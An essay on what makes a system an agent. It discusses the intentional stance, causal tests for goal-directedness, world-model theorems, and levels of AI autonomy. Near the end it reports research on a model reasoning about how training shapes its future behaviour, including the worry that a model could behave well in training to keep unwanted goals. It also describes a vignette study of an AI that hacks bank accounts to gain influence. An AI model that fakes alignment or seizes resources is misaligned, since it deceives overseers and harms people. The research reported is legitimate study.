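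Dennett answers the regress differently. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by tracking particles, and who therefore don't need to treat us as agents. But he argues that if they observe, predict and communicate, they must view themselves as intentional systems. An observer therefore needs no second observer, because observing already involves taking the intentional stance toward oneself. This replaces the regress with a circle. Even if no observer can do without the stance, that doesn't explain how anything became able to take it. For that we need an account of how such systems arise, and the self-maintaining cell is one candidate. The regress therefore leaves a theory of frames incomplete but doesn't refute it.

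### Arbitrary, or relative to a question?

In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), Dennett says that we can switch stances toward a chess computer without inconsistency. Its opponent takes the intentional stance to predict its next move, someone redesigning it takes the design stance to work out how it could play better, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance to find out why it has stopped working. In *True Believers*, Dennett writes that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

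He argues that even the Martians would miss something if they never adopted it toward us. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors using countless different finger movements and sounds, all of which have the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict every movement without noticing what the movements have in common. Or suppose a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. To reach the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision.

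Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a similar idea a condition for using the intentional stance. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli. The goal of getting food unites these behaviors and sets them apart from the rest of what the animal does, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything else that does so. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so we don't need a goal to unite its behavior. The thermostat is therefore such a marginal case because of how it works, not just because of how clever its observers are.

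Some frames are also better than others for a given question. The observer who allowed for changes of goal gave the triangle's path a far higher probability than either of the other explanations did, so that observer's frame is the best of the three for explaining the path. We can't use prediction scores to determine whether anything is good or bad for the triangle itself, so that question needs a different frame.

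The comparison with physics is limited because physicists have equations for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, while *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers no equivalent equations for agency. Until someone provides them, two judgments about agency can be compared only if they rest on the same choices. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* places this restriction on its own claims.

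A verdict is arbitrary if someone picks the frame after seeing the behavior in order to get the answer they want, as happened with the lectern. A householder who wants to know what the thermostat will do on a cold night can reasonably treat it as an agent, and a repairer can reasonably decline to. Neither has a reason to mention goals when describing the rock, unless they choose its goal to match the path it has already taken.

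## Can an experiment show that a system acts for a goal?

Someone who only watches a system can always invent a goal that fits what it did. An experimenter can also change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it then acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

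They contrast a rock with a firm. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider, so its size doesn't depend on the effect it has. The firm sets its price to maximize profit, and would probably charge a different amount if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price.

Watching the two might never reveal this difference, since both could be doing the best thing possible. Kenton and colleagues therefore criticize Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares goal-based and mechanical explanations using only what a system actually does, and so could mistake lucky success for agency. The rock is not the best example, because "it stays where it is" is a very short mechanical explanation, and the method would probably favor it. Their second criticism is stronger. If a system makes only one choice between two options,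 no explanation can be much shorter than the choice itself, so the comparison reveals almost nothing. An experiment can still work in that case, because the system may choose differently when the experimenter changes what each option leads to.

### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1.

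A mouse that chooses to go right can find the cheese in two ways. It can go right when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore choose right, but so will a mouse that always chooses right regardless of where the cheese is likely to be.

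To tell the two mice apart, experimenters can change either probability:

| Chance of moving the chosen way | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

In the second row, the experimenters have moved the cheese to the left. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the move should now choose left. In the third row, the cheese is back in its usual place, but the mouse is now more likely to slip than not. It should again choose left, because it will usually slip and end up on the right. The second test reveals more than the first, because a mouse that simply headed for the smell of cheese would pass the first and fail the second.

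The last row shows why experimenters should change one thing at a time. The two changes cancel out, so even a perfectly informed mouse would keep choosing the right side. A small change can also leave the mouse's choice unchanged. If the chance that the cheese is on the right fell only to 0.6, choosing that side would still succeed 55% of the time.

### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They then add a mechanism variable for each of these variables, which determines how that variable depends on the variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for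 getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

An experimenter can interfere with such a system in two ways. One is to pick the mouse up in a single trial and put it in the left-hand square, which changes its position once but gives it no chance to adapt. The other is to change the ice for every trial, let the mouse learn from repeated attempts, and record its choices once they settle down. Only the second can show whether the mouse's policy depends on the ice.

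To find the arrows, the algorithm varies one variable at a time, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one changes. For the mouse, it finds arrows to the policy from the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. The policy depends on how the sliding and the finding of cheese work, even though the mouse chooses before either happens.

The next step separates what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. Suppose the experimenters give out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. Once the mouse learns this, it has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so there is no later link to cut. The mouse stops responding to the cheese's location only if its choice has no effect, for example because it slides at random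 whichever way it chooses. The algorithm therefore labels getting the cheese as the objective and the mouse's choice as the decision. If several decisions serve the same objective, it assigns them all to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds to every intervention with the best available policy, which no real mouse does. If a system contains agents and they all behave optimally, the algorithm will find them. Otherwise it may label something a decision when it isn't one, so the proof doesn't establish that mice are agents. The algorithm also checks only whether the policy changes, not in which direction, so a mouse that always ran away from cheese would produce the same arrows.

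The algorithm sometimes makes mistakes when there is more than one agent. If a person and a robot work toward exactly the same objective, it counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own success only by influencing how another agent decides.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to systems that recommend content. Such a system might push people toward extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. To prevent this, an earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But if that model were built from records of how past users behaved, a change in how content affects people's opinions would change the records, then the model's predictions, and then the recommendations. By the test, the system could be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although a causal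 graph without the mechanism variables had made it look safe.

### Does the system know what has changed?

A person who wants milk will walk to a shop's old address if they haven't heard that it has moved. A mouse that keeps going right after the cheese has moved may also not know about the move, or it may not care about cheese. So a failure to adapt is evidence against a goal only if we have some other reason to think that the system has learned of the change.

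We can easily tell a person about the change, and a mouse can learn about it from repeated trials. For other systems, the result may depend on how long we wait. A bacterium that swims toward a chemical it can't use may do so all its life, while natural selection gradually produces descendants that ignore the chemical. A single bacterium therefore fails the test, although its lineage may pass if we test it over thousands of generations. This is a difficulty for the definition, because many biologists and philosophers regard a single bacterium swimming toward food as a clear case of agency.

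A change in behavior is usually better evidence than a failure to change, but it needs a control. The mouse may be reacting to something other than the cheese, such as new ice that is unpleasantly cold on one side. One control is to make cheese equally likely everywhere. If the mouse still responds to the ice, something other than cheese must be influencing it.

### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

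The definition excludes an ordinary thermostat, as Miehling and colleagues do, because it can't adapt to a heater that someone has rewired to cool the room. But Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, and conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent because running it in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy generally isn't, because developers usually freeze it when training ends, and it then won't adapt if its actions start having different effects.

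An exception can arise when training covered both kinds of ice and a signal indicates which kind the program is on. The program will then choose right on one kind and left on the other, although its stored policy hasn't changed. Whether it has adapted or is following a fixed policy depends on whether we treat the signal as news about how the world works or as one more observation. The same question arises for a language model that reads about a change in its instructions.

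The verdict on the thermostat is less convincing, because the only part of the larger system that adapts is the designer. Almost any artifact passes the test if we include its maker. By the same reasoning, the rock in the pipe becomes part of an agent if a plumber chose it, since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe.

In an example from *Discovering Agents*, the algorithm places the decision with either a designer or a product, depending on which variables the model includes. The full model includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct. In that model, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and a correct reading as the objective. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out the reading instead, it becomes the objective. Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence.

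They defend including the creation process by arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. That explains well why a thermostat suits its job, but it is a poor reason to call the thermostat an agent. The case for reinforcement learning is better. If we change the environment and run the same training program again, it will produce a different policy without any new decision by a person, whereas a thermostat factory will produce the same thermostats even if we rewire the heaters.

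Whether a system counts as pursuing a goal can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. In one kind of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model these are two agents, and neither pursues the reward, because the actor seeks high predictions and the critic seeks accurate ones. In a coarser model they form a single agent that does pursue the reward. Kenton and colleagues call both models accurate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarser model, and they supply one by showing that it faithfully represents the causal relations in the detailed model.

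Some systems count as agents only because every outcome is equally good for them. To exclude these, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts. The rock doesn't qualify because it does the same thing in every pipe.

### What must an adaptable system have learned?

The mouse can pass its tests without knowing that the exact probabilities are 0.75 and 0.9, because its best choice depends only on whether each one is above or below one half. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that adapts well to a great many changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

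The proof uses the points at which the system switches from one decision to another. Suppose, for example, that an inspector has to say whether each of a series of machines is faulty, without examining it, and scores a point for every correct answer. If 20% are faulty, the best answer is always "sound". Now someone breaks a fraction r of the machines at random and tells the inspector what r is. The chance that a machine is faulty becomes 0.2 + 0.8r, so an inspector who always gives the best answer will switch to "faulty" when r reaches 0.375 and the chance reaches 50%. Anyone who observes the switch can calculate the original 20%, even if the inspector has never mentioned it. Richens and Everitt use the same method, with more variables and many more interventions, to recover the causal relations among everything that affects the score.

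Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases are related to their symptoms. If the doctor's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, an observer can still recover an approximate causal model from them, but it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

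The system must cope with a very large set of interventions, covering every variable that matters to its success. Its decision also can't affect the variables that determine its score. The inspector meets this condition because its answer doesn't break or mend any machines. But the mouse's choice affects where it ends up, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the mouse, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.

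In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do allow actions to change the environment. They vary the system's goal and keep the environment the same. Suppose the mouse will make 20 attempts to go right on the original ice and can choose between two goals, sliding right more than r times or sliding right at most r times. Its first move shows which goal it has picked. When r is 14, "more than 14" has a 62% chance of success, so the first goal is the better choice. When r is 15, "at most 15" has a 59% chance, so the second is better. If the mouse switches goals at 15 out of 20, its policy reflects a probability of about 0.75 that an attempt to go right succeeds.

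The theorem also covers agents that are far from perfect. Suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then recover the probability P of any change in the environment with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.75 and the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the error is at most 0.087 for goals with up to 101 steps, and 0.0087 for goals with up to 10,001. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without an estimate of how likely it is to work.

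Richens and colleagues point out that a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby proves far less than the claim it is known for, that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Under the 1970 result, a policy of doing the same thing in every situation could count as a "model". The theorem by Richens and colleagues requires a model that can predict what will happen next.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than the method needs, at least in very simple worlds.

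The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Cifuentes notes, however, that an agent that observes only part of the state can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof for partly observed environments, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. That first choice is a bet on which of two outcomes is more likely, so it is less surprising that a series of such choices reveals probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalizing the agent for taking too long might make the result false.

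Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. They also have to know the agent's goal before they can recover its model, whereas researchers using inverse reinforcement learning need the model before they can recover the goal. The theorems therefore show what a capable agent must have learned, but an experimenter can't use them to determine whether a system had a goal.

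### Looking at how a system processes information

Another approach avoids goals altogether. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behavior is poor evidence of agency. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, and bad luck can hide an ability, as when the best player at a poker table loses. They sort systems by how they turn input into output:

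- Class I: the output depends only on the present input, and the system has no memory;
- Class II: past inputs also affect the output, but the rule for combining them with the present input stays the same;
- Class III: the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

Leaving out random noise, they describe a Class III system with two equations:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ]

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

I is the input, R is the output, T is the rule that turns one into the other, and G is the rule that updates T. In Class II, T never changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that agency requires Class III processing, but don't think such processing is enough.

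They simulated one device from each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor and an adaptive memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. The adaptive version also adjusts its own sensitivity in response to its recent activity. They fed each device a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The switch produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced a loop, which is a sign of memory, and the loop was the same in every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually moved and changed shape because its response to the same input was changing.

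This method doesn't require guessing a system's goal or having a way to tell the system that the world has changed. It also can't conclude that a thermostat acts for a goal by counting the designer as part of the system. But the classes are hard to apply even to thermostats. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers normally use the two names for the same thing. The simulated switch also turns on and off at fixed intervals regardless of its input, so it behaves more like a heater on a timer than like a thermostat.

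The boundary between Class II and Class III is a more serious problem, because it depends on where an observer draws the line between a system's memory and its rule. Kagan and colleagues treat the extra variables that control the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as part of its rule. But these variables follow fixed equations, just as the ordinary memristor's memory does. If we treat them as more memory, the adaptive memristor has a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. This is a difficulty for Kagan and colleagues because they reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame, on the grounds that agency would then no longer be an objective feature of the system.

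The classification also doesn't depend on whether a system changes its rule because of what its actions achieve. Suppose the adaptive memristor's output drives a motor. If someone reversed the motor without affecting the memristor's input, the memristor would behave exactly as before. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' test even though it is in Class III, while a mouse that learned to choose left on the new ice would pass.

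## What does it mean for an agent to start its own actions?

A mouse that adjusts its choices to the ice has a goal by Kenton and colleagues' test, but it didn't start the trial, because an experimenter put it there. That is awkward for a popular way of telling agents from tools, which is to say that agents initiate and tools wait for someone to invoke them. Invocation is the starting of a system's run by something outside it, such as a user's command or a call from another program. The claim runs together four questions:

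- What starts the run?
- What chooses each next step?
- What decides when to stop?
- Where did the goal come from?

"Stop" here means the normal end of the work, since people can unplug nearly any machine and a client can dismiss a builder halfway through. The table answers the questions for six cases. The contractor is a builder repairing a client's roof. The inbox assistant is an AI program that reads a person's incoming mail and decides when to act, perhaps by drafting a reply or raising an alarm.

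| System | What starts the run? | What chooses each next step? | What decides when to stop? | Where did the goal come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A user pressing keys | A fixed program | The program, once it has the answer | The user |
| Scheduled file-deleting script | The clock, at two in the morning | A fixed rule | The end of the list of files | The administrator who wrote it |
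| Thermostat | A fall in temperature | A fixed rule | A rise in temperature | The householder who set the dial |
| Human contractor | A client's request | The contractor | The contractor, usually with the client's agreement | The client, though the contractor has other reasons for taking the job |
| Agent told to fix a bug | A user's instruction | The agent | The agent, or a limit on time or money | The user |
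| Assistant watching an inbox | The assistant's judgment that a new message needs something | The assistant | The assistant | The user's standing instructions |

Asking whether something chooses its own next steps gives much more familiar results than asking whether it starts without a user, since it groups the contractor with the bug-fixing agent and the inbox assistant. If starting without a user were the test, the script and the thermostat would be agents and the contractor would be a tool. Requiring both would leave only the inbox assistant. Even so, the bug-fixing agent's policy may be as fixed as the script's once training is over. They differ in how much each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The script's steps don't depend on earlier results at all, the thermostat's depend on one temperature reading, and the bug-fixing agent's may depend on everything it has read and tried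 so far.

Whether something starts its own actions also depends on what we count as a run. If each night is a separate run, the clock starts the script. But we could equally say that one long run began when the administrator scheduled the script, in which case a person started it. The same goes for the thermostat that somebody installed last autumn and the assistant that somebody switched on.

Franklin and Graesser left open whether a payroll program would become an agent if it called itself on a certain day of the month. The same program would produce the same payslips, started by a clock instead of a clerk, and it would be odd if this turned a tool into an agent. Their definition excluded the original program and still seems to exclude this one. A program that checked whether the company could afford the wages, and withheld them if it couldn't, would be a more interesting case because it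 would help determine whether the wages were paid.

### The trigger and the wiring

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause makes a movement happen at a particular moment. A structuring cause makes the system respond to that trigger with that movement. When a thermostat turns on a heater, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature, and the structuring cause is the electrician who connected the thermostat to the heater. The two are easy to confuse because either can answer the question of why the heater came on.

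The distinction also helps with the old problem of how lasting beliefs and desires can cause actions. Someone who has believed for years that the bakery opens at seven may get up just as the clock strikes seven. The belief can't explain the timing, because they already held it before then. It can explain why they respond to the clock by going to the bakery instead of going back to sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists structuring causes as one way a lasting mental state could have a role in causing an action.

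Most of what people and animals do has some external trigger, so having one doesn't make a system a tool. A dog runs to the door when it hears keys because walks have followed that sound before, whereas a doorbell rings when a visitor presses the button because somebody wired it to. One possible conclusion is that a system acts of its own accord when its own history supplied the structuring cause, which is whatever set it up to respond to the trigger as it does.

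This works well for the script, whose administrator supplied the rule, and for the contractor, who has learned from years of working on roofs. The bug-fixing agent falls in between. If its developers used reinforcement learning, the results of its past attempts shaped its policy, but the developers also chose the tasks and the rewards. The dog isn't a clear case either, since its owner may have trained it.

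### Starting and steering

Philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiation by the agent, an idea that goes back to Aristotle's account of self-movement. They disagree about what initiation is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* explains. According to the standard theory, an agent initiates an action when the agent's own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it. Opponents think an agent can also begin an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention, and that this power can't be reduced to being moved by reasons. Some treat this power as a special kind of causation by the agent, and others appeal to uncaused acts of will.

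Both sides are talking about starting an *action*, which is different from starting a job. The client starts the roof repair, but the contractor starts each swing of the hammer. The claim that agents initiate is much more plausible for the swings than for the repair. By the standard theory, the bug-fixing agent would also initiate its edits if it has states that deserve to be called beliefs and intentions. It is harder to say what would count as evidence that a machine had an irreducible power to start actions. A random number generator would let it act for no reason, but no one in this debate thinks randomness is enough.

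Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it is under way, not because of how it began. The standard theory identifies an action by its earlier causes, but he objected that causes that are already over can't determine whether the person is in control of the movement now.

Suppose a parent pushes a child on a bicycle. The child did not start the movement, but is riding the bicycle because the child leans and brakes to guide it. If the child instead pushes off deliberately and then faints, the child started the movement but is no longer riding as the bicycle rolls on. Guiding the bicycle doesn't require constant correction. On a smooth, straight path, the child may do nothing for several seconds, but would steer if the wheel began to drift.

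The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kieran Setiya's similar view that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency. Defenders of the standard theory have replied that an intention can keep directing a movement after causing it to start, and several have worked out how. If they are right, Frankfurt has shown only that the theory needs an addition. The fainting child is still a problem for anyone who thinks only how a movement begins matters.

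A thermostat and a file-deletion script can both start without a user, but they differ in guidance. The thermostat responds to the temperature it helps to produce, while the script never checks what its deletions have done. If somebody moves old tax records into the script's target folder one evening, they will be gone by morning. The biological condition of interactional asymmetry also concerns regulating an exchange rather than starting it.

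However, feedback can guide a movement without the agent guiding it. A person's pupils narrow in bright light and widen in the dark, but the person isn't doing either. Frankfurt's account therefore helps to pick out the actions of something we already regard as an agent, but it helps less in deciding whether the thermostat is one.

### Goals that came from someone else

At the symposium that Facal describes, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense has three dimensions: interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. AI agents interact and adapt, he said, but people assign their goals. Clémence Bergerot made a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the system learns from its environment but its designers specify its goal. She concluded that such systems have some dimensions of agency to a limited degree. Participants generally agreed that current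 AI systems pursue assigned objectives. Jeff Sebo objected that we shouldn't hold AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology, upbringing and other outside influences also shape what they want.

The contractor is an agent even though mending this roof was the client's idea, so an assigned goal can't by itself prevent something from being an agent. Cossette-Lefebvre could answer that the contractor had further reasons for taking the job, such as earning a living, and could have turned it down. An agent would then need *some* goal that nobody assigned and that helps explain why it accepts the others. Sebo's point applies again here, since the wish to earn a living also has causes outside the contractor.

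But a goal can have outside causes without anyone having assigned it. Hunger and rent give people reasons to work, though no one chose that goal for them, whereas a developer who trains a model to fix bugs has chosen its goal for the developer's own purposes. Sebo's reply shows that a goal can be someone's own despite its outside causes, but it doesn't show that the same is true of assigned goals.

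A person can also be given a goal deliberately, as when parents raise a child to take over the family firm. If the child grows up, thinks the goal over and keeps it, most people would say it has become the child's own. This suggests that being able to question a goal matters more than where it came from. But that would make self-directedness part of the stronger kind of agency that involves reflection. A bacterium would then not be self-directed, because it can't question its goals, even though nobody assigned them.

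Evidence from October 2026 suggests that AI systems can bring up considerations that people have not given them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. They found this while reading transcripts of standard behavioral tests at the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The model considered that its outputs might become training data, and that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in later situations, and took this into account when deciding how to act in what it believed was training. Højmark and Newman had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

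So the model raised a subject that nobody had put to it and that went well beyond the task. Because the testers had started the runs, this is evidence about how the model chose its next steps, not about what started it. It is weaker evidence of a goal that nobody assigned, because in the examples the model appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. Researchers could test whether it really had the goal of protecting those goals by varying whether its outputs would be used for training and checking whether its behavior changed accordingly.

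Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, from reasoning about the training setup and how to earn reward. If so, training caused the habit, though presumably nobody set out to teach it, so it would be neither assigned nor self-generated. People acquire many of their wants in roughly this way, which somewhat supports Sebo's comparison. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with unwanted goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals and pursue them later.

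### Deciding whether to do anything

Unlike the bug-fixing agent, the inbox assistant has to judge whether there is any work to do. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. The theory, which Ferreira has not yet tested, starts from the observation that most current AI agents still wait for a prompt, a schedule or some other event. They may then do long and complicated work, but they don't decide to start it.

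An agent that starts its own actions has to judge when to interrupt the user, as well as notice what is happening. In Ferreira's example, a personal agent notices three things at nearly the same time. An important system at the user's workplace has sent a critical warning, relatives are exchanging messages about a school event, and a health monitor shows that the user has been sitting still for hours. Ferreira thinks the agent should raise the warning immediately, mention the health alert at the next pause and summarize the family messages later. If the messages said that one of the children was on the way to the hospital, they would come first, and the warning could wait or go to a colleague.

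Ferreira divides an agent's behavior into episodes, each serving one intention. A commanded episode begins when someone tells the agent what to do. A proactive episode begins when the agent compares what it observes with its standing commitments and the case for acting on one of them passes a threshold, which varies with the situation. If several pass, the agent chooses the one with the highest priority. It may then act, ask a question, keep watching or deliberately leave the matter alone. Ferreira counts restraint as behavior, so an episode may involve no visible action.

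For Ferreira, a system that acts only when told can still be an agent if it has at least some perception, intent, constraint and feedback, and some way of weighing what matters. Ferreira classes a schedule as an outside activation, so the nightly script doesn't count as starting its own actions. Proactiveness is less demanding in the weak notion of agency, where a contractor who came to replace a few tiles shows it by reporting a rotten beam.

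It is hard to separate a judgment from a trigger. Ferreira says a rule such as "alert the user if this sensor passes this level" picks out a category in advance, while judgment can treat the same event as urgent one day and irrelevant the next. But a threshold on a weighted score is also a rule, with more inputs. A script that checked the calendar and free disk space before deleting files would also treat the same file differently on different days. The difference seems to be one of degree, in how much of the situation can affect the decision. It would be a good sign if the assistant also responded to consequences, for example by raising fewer alerts of a kind that had proved useless to the user.

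Ferreira also sets aside where the goals came from. On this theory, an agent is "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorization they can revoke, and "autonomous" if nobody does, even if its goals came from outside. A coding agent working for a developer is delegated, whereas a program that plays games against itself is autonomous. This is a sensible way to determine who is answerable for an agent's behavior, but it leaves Cossette-Lefebvre's question open, because revoking a mandate changes who has authority over a system without changing the system's goals.

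### What is left for the user

Autonomy can also be graded by how much the user still has to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent's design allows it to operate without its user. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that designers choose the level, they imagine a user at every level asking the same model, with the same software tools, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

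| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, while the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's advice, such as which literature to explore |
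| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off switch |

All five levels of autonomy in Feng and colleagues' scheme, even the highest, begin with a request, because the scheme defines the user as whoever issues it. The levels differ in who chooses the steps and who decides when the work is finished. In one respect, the lowest level involves more initiative than the highest. A level 1 agent may watch what the user is doing and offer help that nobody requested, though it can't act on its suggestions until the user approves them.

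The user can also be another AI system. If a chatbot passes a person's medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user and the person is still the chatbot's user. One system can therefore be invoked and invoke another in the same conversation. If the specialist asks a question in return, the roles stay the same, because it is still responding to the chatbot's request.

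Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they take to be the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many software tools but keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. So we can infer little about how much a system chooses from how autonomous it is in this sense.

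They also propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise a user on standby provides approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the required standard. This test fits badly with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. It would place a badly built agent at a lower level because of its failures, even if the agent was designed to work entirely alone, with no role for the user.

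### Whom people hold responsible

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how these differences affect ordinary people's judgments. Participants in the UK and the US read an invented story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They then gave the user and the AI separate ratings, from 0 to 100, for how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

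In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the low-agency version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the medium-agency version, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In the high-agency version, the AI works out for itself that money would give it more influence over society, and hacks the accounts to get it. The table shows the average ratings.

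| Version | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the means? | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | User | User | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | User | AI | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | AI | AI | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The ratings reversed when the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, so these participants seem to have cared little about the issue that divided Cossette-Lefebvre and Sebo. They also gave the user about 48 for causality in the high version, in which the user supplied neither the goal nor the means. Perhaps they thought that merely using the system contributed to the outcome.

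However, when the AI chose its method, it also chose to break the law. In the medium version only the AI does anything wrong, so participants may have been responding to its wrongdoing rather than its freedom to choose. In an earlier study, 50 people read the medium story and explained their ratings. Intent or foreseeability came up in 26% of their explanations, autonomy in 20% and the breaking of a norm in 18%. Separating these influences would require a story in which the AI chooses a lawful method that still causes the losses, and none of Carro and Lagnado's five studies includes one.

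Another 160 people read versions with the roles reversed, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI specified both the goal and the means, participants rated the human at about 84 for causality and the AI at about 56. An AI that obeyed a human's instructions in the earlier versions had received only 62.2. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to disobey, so a human who complies seems to share the intention behind the instructions. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the human's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30.

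A fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the low-agency version, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave causality ratings of 86 to the user who had ordered the hacking, 78 to the developer and 54 to the AI. The difference between the user and the developer was not significant. The developer did nothing on the day of the theft, so in Dretske's terms participants gave a structuring cause nearly as much weight as the triggering cause. In the medium-agency version, adding the developer significantly lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

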